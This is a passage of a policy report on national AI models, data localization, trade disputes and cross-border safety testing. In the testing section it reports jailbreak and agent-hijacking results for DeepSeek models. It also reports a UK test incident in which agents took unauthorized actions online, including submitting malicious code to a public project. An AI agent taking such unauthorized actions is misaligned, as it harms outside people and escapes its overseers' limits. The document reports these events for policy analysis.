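The promises have weak points. The consumer commitments do not clearly cover a chatbot that a ministry builds for itself on OpenAI's models. Tone and substance are also hard to separate. Calling a 1970s insurgency a "rebellion" or a "liberation struggle" changes only the wording, yet it takes a side. Outsiders would struggle to check compliance without comparing many national versions. OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026, so the wording may change, but the February rules are the most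 detailed public account of what it will and won't adapt for a country.

### Whether a base model's politics survive retraining

If a country builds its model on Qwen or Llama, the new model may inherit political tendencies along with grammar and coding skill. The evidence suggests retraining can change these tendencies quite easily but does not reliably remove them.

In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original censored. For the retraining, Perplexity collected about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored subjects, a dataset small enough for almost any government to assemble.

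*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) searched for subjects that models refuse to discuss. It tested smaller versions of DeepSeek's R1 and Perplexity's R1 1776, both built on Meta's Llama. The DeepSeek model gave answers in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions despite its American base, so training on R1's output had passed on at least some of R1's censorship. The search did not find such refusals in the Perplexity model, but some reappeared in a compressed copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

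Retraining may therefore have hidden the old behavior without fully erasing it. Compression is a standard way to run a large model on cheap hardware, and a government with few chips is especially likely to use it. Such a government should test the compressed copy as well as the original.

Experiments on Llama also show how much a small addition can change a model's answers. Waight and colleagues shifted a Llama model's answers in China's favor with a few million tokens of scripted news. Buyl and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They placed Silma, a Saudi model built on Google's Gemma, at the nationalist end of their scale and Google's own Gemini near the opposite end. Gemma and Gemini are different models and the test languages differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but a shared origin at Google did not guarantee similar politics.

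Everyday values may be harder to change than political answers. The Indian models that Agarwal and colleagues tested were no closer to Indian norms than global models were. Some were built on foreign base models, whose values may have survived further training, or the added Indian text may not have expressed the values Indians report in surveys. Political retraining may work better because it targets a specific list of subjects, while nobody wrote thousands of examples of how an Indian family settles an argument.

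Singapore's switch from Llama to Qwen as the base for its SEA-LION models offers a natural experiment. Researchers could ask Qwen3-32B, SEA-LION v4 and an earlier Llama-based SEA-LION the same questions about Taiwan. If SEA-LION v4 gave the same answers as Qwen, that would suggest the base model matters more than the country that adapted it.

### Export controls on models and chips

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

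The withdrawal showed foreign hospitals and ministries that access to the best American models can stop without warning. Running the same models under licence in a domestic data centre would not have helped, but a downloaded model would have kept working.

The risk of an interruption gives governments a reason to hold model weights, but not necessarily to train their own models. A country that only wants protection against a 19-day interruption can keep a copy of Qwen or Llama on its own servers for much less than the cost of a national model. Training from scratch becomes more attractive if the country also fears that new open-weight releases will stop, or distrusts what a foreign developer may have put in them.

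In draft controls of 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

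The exemption protects countries that have already downloaded a Chinese model. It gives them less assurance about future models, because even a simplified licence has to be obtained. Projects that depend on private Chinese technology are more exposed to restrictions. CNAS reports that Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, received direct technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI and reportedly has a proprietary Chinese base. Similar help might require permission in future if it involved one of the listed technologies.

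The United States has interrupted access to its best closed models, while China has proposed rules that restrict open releases less than private deals. If both countries stay on this course, governments that worry about being cut off will see open Chinese weights as the safer choice, even if they dislike the models' political slant.

### A few blocs or many national models

Frazier (2025) argues in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, a Lawfare article, that dependence on foreign chips, energy or talent will eventually produce many national models. Frazier expects governments to find this dependence increasingly intolerable as AI becomes central to national power, and to move gradually toward full domestic control. The article's main example is a Biden administration rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to American chips and capped purchases by most of the world. The Trump administration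 dropped that rule in May 2025, before it took effect, but the June 2026 withdrawal has since given governments a better reason to worry.

There are some signs of the shift. The number of from-scratch projects in the CNAS index has roughly doubled every year, and the share of all projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that mistrust of American providers is pushing middle powers toward domestic computing and open-source models. Small models are also improving. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think, an open American model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

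But countries that want independence do not necessarily have the chips for it. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all publicly disclosed investment in the index, and 40% of the countries in it back only one project. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which partners decide how to configure AI systems and what rules govern their use, while the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud services remain American or under American control. Chatham House counts domestic data centres as a partial gain in sovereignty even if foreign firms build them. That is fair for access and continuity, but a data centre that runs only foreign models does not add a new national perspective to the models available.

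Countries could also pool their resources to build an alternative to the American and Chinese ecosystems, using open-source models and varied hardware. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* calls this a "third stack". Members would have to agree on common standards and buy together. The United States might see the project as a threat and offer individual countries better terms to stay out.

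Dependence will probably lead to a few families of base models with many national versions, because sharing a base model is cheaper than training a new one and retraining is cheap enough for each country to adjust it. These families would not be the political blocs Tran fears, because a government can change a base model's answers or switch to another base, as Singapore did. The UAE, Stargate's first major foreign partner, also has a national model project that uses Qwen.

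## What trade disputes over data rules have changed

Many recent trade agreements restrict data localization, so a country that wants to require it may already have promised its trading partners not to. The United States has also used tariffs and diplomatic pressure against localization rules. So far, governments have responded with promises more often than by repealing laws, and the disputes have rarely addressed AI training. If the agreements or US pressure worked well, localization rules might disappear before they had much effect on AI models.

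### The bans and their exceptions

The USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, has separate clauses for sending data and storing it. Under Article 19.11, no government may "prohibit or restrict" cross-border electronic transfers of information, including personal information, if the transfer is part of a company's business. Under Article 19.12, no government may require a company to use or locate computing facilities in its territory as a condition of doing business there. Training a commercial model is part of a company's business, so both clauses should cover it.

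Governments can still restrict transfers for reasons of public policy. *More on Exceptions Language in Digital Trade Agreements* (2021), a post on a trade-law blog, discusses the wording of this exception, which amounts to a four-part test:

1. The measure is necessary to achieve a legitimate public policy objective.
2. The government does not apply it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably.
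3. It is not a disguised restriction on trade.
4. It restricts transfers no more than the objective requires.

A footnote in the USMCA makes the test stricter. A measure fails if it treats transfers differently only because they cross a border, in a way that puts another member's service suppliers at a competitive disadvantage.

The USMCA's storage clause has no such exception. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-industry blog, points out that the equivalent clause in the Trans-Pacific Partnership had one. Its successor, the CPTPP, kept the exception for its members, which include Japan, Canada, Malaysia and Britain. A USMCA government that requires local storage has to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, such as the one for national security.

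RCEP, an Asian agreement that includes China and Indonesia, is much more lenient. It lets each government decide whether a restriction is necessary, and other members cannot challenge that decision before a panel.

At the USMCA's 2026 review, the United States declined to renew the agreement in its current form. The digital trade chapter was still in force and unchanged on 18 October, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), a guide for customs professionals.

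### A rule that training text must stay at home

Suppose a CPTPP member passes a law under which anyone who collects text in the country to train AI must store it there and may not send copies abroad. Ministers say the law will protect the national language and help writers get paid.

The CPTPP's digital chapter does not apply to information that a government holds or that others hold on its behalf. A national library could therefore refuse to let its archive leave the country without having to qualify for the chapter's exception. The government does need the exception to restrict transfers of privately held text.

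Under the first part of the test, a law must be necessary to achieve a legitimate objective. The agreement doesn't define a legitimate objective, but protecting a language or paying writers would probably qualify. Showing that the law is necessary is harder, because keeping a novel on a domestic server doesn't pay its author. A licence fee would be a more direct way to pay writers.

Whether a data localization law discriminates against foreign companies depends on its details. A law that binds every developer equally on paper still costs a foreign company more, since it has to rent or build servers in the country while its local competitors may already have them. That alone might not make the law lose a trade dispute, but an exemption for a domestic company that trains abroad probably would. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the United States restricted online gambling to protect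 public morals, but the American defence still failed because one US law appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races.

On the third part, a panel would look at how the law works and perhaps at what ministers said about it. If the industry minister had promised that the law would give the national model a head start, the government would struggle to present it as a cultural measure.

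The law would most likely fail on the fourth part. Much of the text is already on the open web, where foreign crawlers can copy it, so banning exports by companies in the country achieves little. For unpublished text, the government could use contracts, consent rules or fees, which restrict trade less than a ban.

A narrower law would be easier to defend. If it covered only conversations with medical chatbots, and the government could show that foreign agencies could otherwise read them, a contract might not be an adequate alternative. A ban on exporting all training text would come closest to creating a data silo, and it would also be the hardest to defend.

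A company can't bring such a case itself. It has to persuade its government to bring one, and that government may have data rules of its own that it doesn't want challenged.

### The United States drops its demands at the WTO

The United States once wanted such bans to apply much more widely. In 2019 the first Trump administration proposed them in e-commerce talks among a large group of WTO members. Its proposals would have guaranteed free data flows and prohibited data localization and mandatory reviews of software source code.

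On 25 October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for all three, as the law firm Wiley reported in *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023). An American official quoted in a Reuters report in the Arizona Digital Free Press said trade policy had to balance "the right to regulate in the public interest" with the need to address anticompetitive behavior by digital companies. In other words, the administration did not want to promise other countries to leave data and source code alone while it was still deciding how to regulate them at home.

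Business groups and some members of Congress objected that the decision would disadvantage American companies. *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that Congress had approved these negotiating aims by large majorities.

Without American support, the group dropped the bans on localization. The text that Australia, Japan and Singapore published for it in July 2024 covers matters such as electronic signatures and customs duties on digital transmissions, but makes no general commitment on data flows. It also explicitly protects privacy laws that set conditions on transfers. India and some other members have opposed making the text part of the WTO's rules, which requires consensus. Even if they agreed, countries could keep all their existing localization laws.

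This dispute therefore left national rules unchanged and prevented a new international limit on them. The American official's stated reasons were about regulating digital companies in general, not AI training.

### Indonesia and Malaysia

The second Trump administration again sought data commitments, but from one country at a time and in exchange for lower tariffs. Malaysia signed such a deal in October 2025 and Indonesia in February 2026.

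The *Indonesia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) obliges Indonesia to ensure the transfer of data "across trusted borders with appropriate protection for the conduct of business". The digital trade articles don't define "trusted borders" or "appropriate protection". Indonesia must also consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement with another country if that agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Malaysia's deal has a similar clause on data transfers.

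The United States and Indonesia describe Indonesia's commitment on data transfers differently, and its vague wording allows both readings. The United States wanted open transfers, while *Indonesia, US Reach Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, from Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat, refers to "limited" transfers that follow national law.

The most concrete change would be to payment data. Indonesia has let most private companies store their data abroad since 2019, but it kept stricter rules for finance. According to *Indonesia and US Sign Trade Deal*, by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, Indonesia would let American payment networks operate without localizing financial data. This would narrow an existing localization rule, but the records it covers are of little use for training a chatbot.

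None of this has taken effect. The agreement enters into force 90 days after both countries confirm they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. Antara News still called it "proposed" on 7 October 2026 (*Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal*, 2026). Meanwhile, Indonesia is still writing its own transfer rules. On 6 October, its parliament passed a bill that regulates data transfers abroad (Faisol, *RUU Satu Data Indonesia Disahkan, Atur Transfer Data ke Luar Negeri*, 2026).

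Both countries also have less reason to keep their promises than when they negotiated them. The deals offered relief from tariffs that President Trump had imposed under emergency powers, but those tariffs were struck down in February 2026. Indonesia's deal lets the United States impose new tariffs for a wide range of reasons, so Indonesia could change its data rules and still face higher tariffs.

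Neither dispute was about AI training. The transfer clauses are broad enough to cover training data, but Indonesia's digital trade articles don't mention it. Their wording also differs from that of the older free-flow clauses, because "trusted borders" would let Indonesia send data to the United States and refuse to send them to China. If many countries signed similar deals and interpreted them that way, data would move freely within an American bloc and less freely out of it. That would be closer to the division Tran fears than to the universal free flow Washington proposed in 2019, although public web text would still cross between the blocs.

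### Brazil's transfer rules escape a finding

The Brazilian case is the clearest test of how American pressure can affect a data transfer rule, because Brazil's rule was one of the original complaints. The United States brought the case under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it penalise foreign practices that it considers unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden American commerce. A practice can be "unreasonable" even if it breaks no international agreement, so Brazil couldn't rely on the four-part test.

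The US trade representative's office (USTR) opened an investigation of Brazil in July 2025. Its notice, *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), accused Brazil of "overly broad restrictions" on sending personal data abroad. It said these might stop companies from processing data or providing services from American servers. It also complained about court orders to social media companies, Brazil's public payment system Pix, ethanol tariffs and deforestation, among other things.

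The advocacy group Public Citizen defended Brazil's transfer rules, arguing that the United States has similar restrictions, some of them stricter, and that a finding against Brazil would invite other countries to challenge the American rules. One such restriction is the Justice Department's rule on bulk data, which took effect three months before the investigation opened.

USTR (2026) announced on 1 June that it had found against Brazil in all six areas it had investigated, but the practices it condemned did not include the transfer rules. Government of Brazil's *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) points out that USTR declined, in a footnote to its notice, to make a finding on them "at this time". The digital part of the case rested on the court orders and Pix instead.

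The United States could still return to the subject, and the footnote contains no judgment that Brazil's rules are fair. Public Citizen's argument may have had some influence, or there may have been little evidence of harm to American companies.

On 15 July the trade representative imposed a 25% tariff on many Brazilian goods. A separate investigation into forced labour led to an additional 12.5% tariff on a range of products. Brazil has kept its data transfer rules, which the official findings did not require it to change.

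AI training was not among the digital trade complaints either. The opening notice doesn't mention the 2024 order that stopped Meta from training on Brazilians' posts, although few Brazilian decisions had affected an American AI developer so directly. The order had been lifted by then, which may explain the omission.

Xinhua's *Brazil criticizes U.S. tariffs as unjustified* (2026) reports that Brazil and the United States agreed on 31 August to keep negotiating. Brazil also took the tariffs to the WTO. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel. A country can normally do this only once, so Brazil can probably get a panel by asking again. But either side could prevent a final ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has no judges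 while the United States opposes new appointments. The panel would rule on the American tariffs, not on Brazil's data law.

### The cable to American diplomats

A State Department cable of 18 February 2026, signed by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, told diplomats to lobby against foreign rules on how American technology companies handle data. The cable said such rules would "disrupt global data flows, increase costs and cybersecurity risks", according to a report in The Jerusalem Post by Reuters, which saw the cable. It also said the rules could interfere with AI-related services.

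A cable instructs US diplomats to promote other frameworks for moving data across borders, according to CADE's *US diplomats instructed to oppose foreign data sovereignty laws*. The cable doesn't oblige any foreign government to change its rules. The term "AI-related services" is also loose. A rule that keeps chat logs in a country can make a chatbot more expensive to run there without removing any text from the model's training data.

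The cable is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's bulk-data rule, which restricts transfers on national security grounds. A government worried about American surveillance could give much the same reason for restricting transfers to the United States. American officials can answer that China and the United States don't pose the same risk, but then they are arguing about which countries to trust and conceding that some restrictions are reasonable.

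### What localization costs in the OECD-WTO model

American officials say that localization is expensive. The best-known estimates come from the 2025 study by OECD/WTO, which modelled several sets of rules:

| Rules | Effect on world GDP |
|---|---|
| Every country fully restricts data flows | −4.5% |
| Countries allow data flows with safeguards | +1.7% |
| Every country requires local storage but allows transfers | A fall of less than 0.1% |
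| Countries require local storage and ban transfers in a few sectors | −0.5% |

With world GDP at roughly $110 trillion, the first loss would be about $5 trillion and the last about $550 billion. Full restriction would also cut exports by 8.5%. That scenario, in which all countries close their borders to data at once, is far from anything that exists.

ITIF's *Data Flow, Data Storage Prohibitions Could Have Sizeable Impact on Global GDP* (2025) explains that the estimates draw on a business questionnaire, statistical estimates, and the WTO's Global Trade Model. This kind of model represents the world as a set of economies whose industries buy from and sell to one another. Researchers change the cost of trading, let prices and production adjust, and compare the result with a scenario without the change.

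Data rules raise companies' costs, but the study assumes that good privacy protection also builds trust, making people more willing to do business across borders. Under this assumption, open data flows with safeguards produce a better result than removing every rule. The size of the benefit depends on how much trust the safeguards create, which is harder to measure than costs such as servers. The study warns that its analysis has limitations.

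Most of the cost of data localization comes from banning transfers. If every country required companies to keep a local copy but let data leave, the world economy would lose little, though the expense could matter to a small company paying for servers in a dozen countries. A broad campaign against "localization" therefore groups together rules with very different costs.

These estimates don't measure how data rules affect AI models, such as how well a chatbot writes Malay or what it says about Taiwan. A rule's economic cost is also a poor predictor of those effects. India's payment rule may cost banks a good deal without changing chatbots, and a ban on exporting a small language's main archive could affect chatbots with little effect on GDP.

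### Protecting industry or regulating AI

Critics of localization say that governments use privacy and security as cover for protecting local companies, and they are sometimes right. *United States International Trade Commission fact-finding investigation*, testimony from the Washington think tank Brookings, sensibly distinguishes localization rules that serve legitimate goals from those that are digital protectionism. A rule's design often shows which kind it is. A government that only needs to inspect company records can demand access to them wherever they are, as Denmark now does. If it insists on domestic servers for data that raise no privacy or security concern, the likeliest beneficiaries are domestic data centres.

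Opponents of free-flow clauses say these clauses also protect an industry, though a different one. A civil-society letter published by the rights group Article 19 (2024) says governments put the clauses into trade agreements at the request of large digital companies. *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO’s Digital Trade Negotiations*, a book chapter that uses Canada as its example, argues that the country's existing commitments could undermine data protection policies it has not yet adopted. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, extends this concern to AI policy.

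The exceptions answer only part of this objection. A government has to justify its law after passing it, and the panel may find that a less restrictive alternative was available, even if the legislature had rejected that alternative as unworkable. A small country might drop a reasonable law rather than risk losing access to a large market. Such decisions leave little public trace, so the lack of successful challenges to AI laws doesn't prove that the clauses have no effect.

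For AI regulation, the clauses on source code may matter more than those on data. Under its agreement, Indonesia may not demand source code "or other proprietary knowledge" from American companies as a condition of doing business. A regulator may still require source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation or inspection. A rule that every developer must hand over its code before launching a model would be harder to justify. Model weights aren't source code in the ordinary sense. They probably count as proprietary knowledge, so the ban would apply to them, but the exception for regulators doesn't clearly cover them.

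## Testing a model's safety across borders

A government whose citizens use a foreign model may want to know whether the model helps criminals, leaks private data or acts against its users' wishes. This testing, called safety evaluation, often involves a tester in one country and a developer in another. Data rules rarely stop a foreign tester from observing what a model does, especially if its weights are public, but they make it much harder to find out how the developer built the model.

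### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator can learn a lot about a model by asking it questions and scoring the answers. Transcripts of real conversations show problems that invented questions miss. Training records can show whether the developer trained the model on the test questions, and staff can explain decisions that nobody wrote down.

The table shows which rules can keep each of these from a foreign evaluator. A blocking rule is a law that forbids handing data to a foreign authority unless the home government or a treaty allows it.

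| What the evaluator needs | Localization or transfer rule | Secrecy or blocking rule | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the running model | Rarely a barrier | Rarely a barrier | Can cut off access |
| The weights | Only if personal data can come out | Trade secrecy, unless public | Can stop closed weights |
| Test questions | Rarely a barrier | Can stop classified questions | Can stop some technical questions |
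| Transcripts of real use | Can stop them | Can stop them | Rarely a barrier |
| Training records | Can stop them | Can stop them | Can stop technical details |
| Staff answers | Only for restricted data | Can stop them | Can stop technical details |

Test questions travel from the tester to the developer. An institute with secret questions about biological weapons will hesitate to send them to a foreign company's servers, where the company could keep them or train on them. American export law can also apply to answers from staff, because telling a foreigner controlled technical information can count as an export even if both people are in the same room in California.

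### Three blocking rules

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law is the broadest of the three. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), organizations and individuals in China "must not provide data stored within the mainland territory" to foreign justice or law enforcement institutions unless the Chinese authorities approve. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or not, so the article covers test logs and training records even if they contain no personal information. It less clearly covers an engineer's spoken recollection. Fines start at 100,000 yuan and reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases, when the authorities can also revoke a company's licence. A large AI company would probably fear losing its licence more than the fine.

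Localization brings more data under Article 36, which applies to whatever is stored in mainland China. A developer that must keep its chat logs there can't avoid the article by moving them to Singapore.

Article 41 of China's Personal Information Protection Law sets the same condition for personal information. American courts have not always accepted it as a reason to withhold evidence. In cases from 2022 and 2023, judges ordered companies to hand over evidence, reasoning that another article allows processing that a legal duty requires. The TLB litigation blog post *Applying China’s Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests* argues persuasively that the judges misread the law. The exception they used removes the need for a person's consent, but Article 41 doesn't depend on consent. The post recommends sending requests through China's Ministry of Justice under the Hague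 Evidence Convention. That route is for courts, so a safety institute could not use it on its own.

It is unclear whether a safety institute counts as a "law enforcement institution." The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models and has no power to punish anyone. But the Chinese term can include regulators, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls. A cautious Chinese developer would probably ask for permission before answering CAISI's questions.

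Article 48 of the GDPR is milder. A foreign judgment or official decision ordering a European company to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The company may still disclose the data voluntarily if it meets the GDPR's other conditions.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) apply the article to any official request for personal data from a foreign public body, whether or not the company faces a penalty for refusing. The examples include financial regulators and agencies that approve medical devices, so a foreign AI regulator would presumably count too. The company needs a legal basis for disclosing the data and a separate ground for sending them abroad, and the request provides neither. If a treaty lets the two governments cooperate on the matter, the company should generally refer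 the foreign authority to its counterpart in the company's own country.

Article 48 of the GDPR does not apply if an American agency asks a developer in California for transcripts and the developer requests them from its Irish subsidiary. The subsidiary must still follow the ordinary transfer rules, but those are easier to satisfy while the Data Privacy Framework remains in force.

### Joint tests in ten languages

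Governments that cooperate on testing have mostly avoided these problems by choosing models and questions that need no confidential data from a developer. Their main forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

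The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first exercise, a pilot, in November 2024. It tested the academic knowledge and multilingual ability of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and whether the model made up facts. Members ran the tests on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and examined how differences in method affected the results. The published lessons were mostly about procedure.

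The second exercise, which is more relevant to local languages, took place in early 2025. The network presented it in Paris that February in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore, Japan and Britain led it. The members tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

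The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. AI judges and human reviewers disagreed about some answers, which matters for an institute without Telugu speakers, since it would have to rely on the AI judge. Literal translation also caused problems, because a prompt can lose its local meaning even when every word is translated correctly.

A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The institutes focused on how to run such tests, so the exercise did not rank models by safety.

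The United States belongs to the network and is home to most frontier developers, but UK AISI does not name it among the participants in the third exercise. The Australian government's account of the second, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), does not mention it either. China is not a member. In July 2026 it launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) treats this as part of a bid to shape global rules for AI.

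### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has nevertheless tested a series of Chinese models without needing their makers' help. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Beijing company's weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on rented servers. It checked its setup by reproducing results that Z.ai had published on two benchmarks. No Chinese company had to hand over any records, so no question arose under Article 36.

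In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

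CAISI also measures agreement with Chinese state narratives. For each question, it calculates the percentage of the Communist Party's talking points that a model's answer supports, then averages the results. DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, while the American models scored 2% to 3%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025 with a larger set of questions, scored 7% in English and about 26% in Chinese, with minimal scores in Spanish and Arabic.

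This is better evidence of slant than of censorship, which is what CAISI says it measures, because refusals would presumably score low. The American government also had a commercial interest in the results. The commerce secretary announced the DeepSeek findings as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Public weights offer some protection against a biased tester, because a sceptical institute in another country can download the same model and run its own test.

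Not having a model's weights can limit how testers evaluate it. In July 2026, British and American testers examined Kimi K3 a few days before its planned open release, while someone else was still hosting it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that this arrangement limited them to a selection of cyber tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The estimate of its overall cyber ability was less certain than the estimates for other models because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were released.

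Even with the weights, an outside tester depends on the developer in small ways. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Downloading the weights also doesn't give the tester the training records or access to the staff who could explain them. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, or future export licensing prevented them from doing so, CAISI would lose most of its current access.

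### A British test that reached an outside project

A developer on good terms with a tester can give it deeper access than the public gets. American companies let Britain's institute test their closed models with some safeguards switched off. In July 2026 this led to an incident that affected people outside the institute and the developer.

The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert, then notified the platform that hosts the project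 and contacted others affected.

The tests used settings the companies don't offer to the public, and the institute can't yet tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate such agents safely.

No data rule would have prevented this. The developer had agreed to the test, and British law did not require anyone to ask the maintainers of foreign software if they wanted to take part. International agreements on testing usually cover what a tester may see. They will also need to specify who is responsible for the damage if a test in one country harms someone in another.

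### Why a pass in one country may not carry over

Suppose a model fails on 1% of risky requests in English and 10% in Malay. If $u_k$ is the share of requests in language $k$ and $f_k$ is the failure rate in that language, the overall failure rate is

$$F = \sum_k u_k f_k.$$

If a model fails on 1% of English requests and 10% of Malay requests, it will fail 1.45% of the time in a country where 95% of requests are in English and the rest are in Malay. It will fail 8.2% of the time in a country where 80% are in Malay and the rest are in English. The numbers are invented, but the network's exercise found that safeguards vary by language, and CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking show a large gap in political slant between languages. A regulator in Kuala Lumpur therefore can't adopt a British result without knowing which languages the British tested.

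Countries also disagree about what counts as harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, built a test of legal compliance from Chinese and EU rules, with more than 4,435 questions on bias, fairness, privacy and values. Each question has a list of things an answer must include and a list of things it must not. If an answer covers $c$ of $m$ required items and breaks $v$ of $n$ prohibitions, its score is

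$$100\% \times \left[0.6\,\frac{c}{m} + 0.4\left(1 - \frac{v}{n}\right)\right].$$

The result depends on who writes the lists. In a hypothetical example, a model answers a question about a national war hero. Country A's lawyers require the facts and the main criticisms, and prohibit insults. Country B's lawyers require only the facts, and prohibit both criticism and insults. A polite answer with the facts and the criticisms scores 100% in country A and 80% in country B. Without the criticisms, the answer scores 70% in A and 100% in B.

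Zhang and colleagues treat Chinese and EU law as complementary and combine them in one benchmark. This makes sense for privacy, where the two overlap a good deal, but on political questions a combined score could hide a direct conflict. For example, CAISI treats agreement with the Party's talking points as a fault, while China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 penalises answers that harm the national image.

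A tester may also examine a different version from the one people use, which could be DeepSeek's filtered app or a ChatGPT adapted to local law. CAISI warns that Z.ai's hosted service could give different results from the downloaded GLM-5.2, especially on safeguards. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. A certificate for "GLM-5.2" would therefore need to specify the weights, the standing instructions, the filters and the host.

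### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

Financial auditing offers a precedent for inspecting records that a foreign government wants to keep at home. American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including foreign companies. The board works in more than 50 jurisdictions. China, citing state secrecy and sovereignty, would not let firms in mainland China and Hong Kong give the board full access to their papers, so an accounting firm with a Chinese client listed in New York could not satisfy both governments.

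American and Chinese regulators signed a memorandum in 2013, but negotiations over access continued for years, as Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) recounts. In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required American markets to stop trading a company's shares if China blocked complete inspections of its audit firm for three years in a row. Hundreds of companies were at risk. The PCAOB made its first formal finding of obstruction in 2021.

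In August 2022 the board reached an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) sets out three main terms:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Inspectors may see complete audit papers, with nothing removed, and keep information they need.
- They may interview anyone who worked on the audits.

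Inspectors began work in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. The first reports, in May 2023, listed serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits examined.

Inspections were still under way in October 2026, when the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, visited China for the first time and observed some in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that Washington had stepped up its scrutiny of the agreement by then. According to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards.

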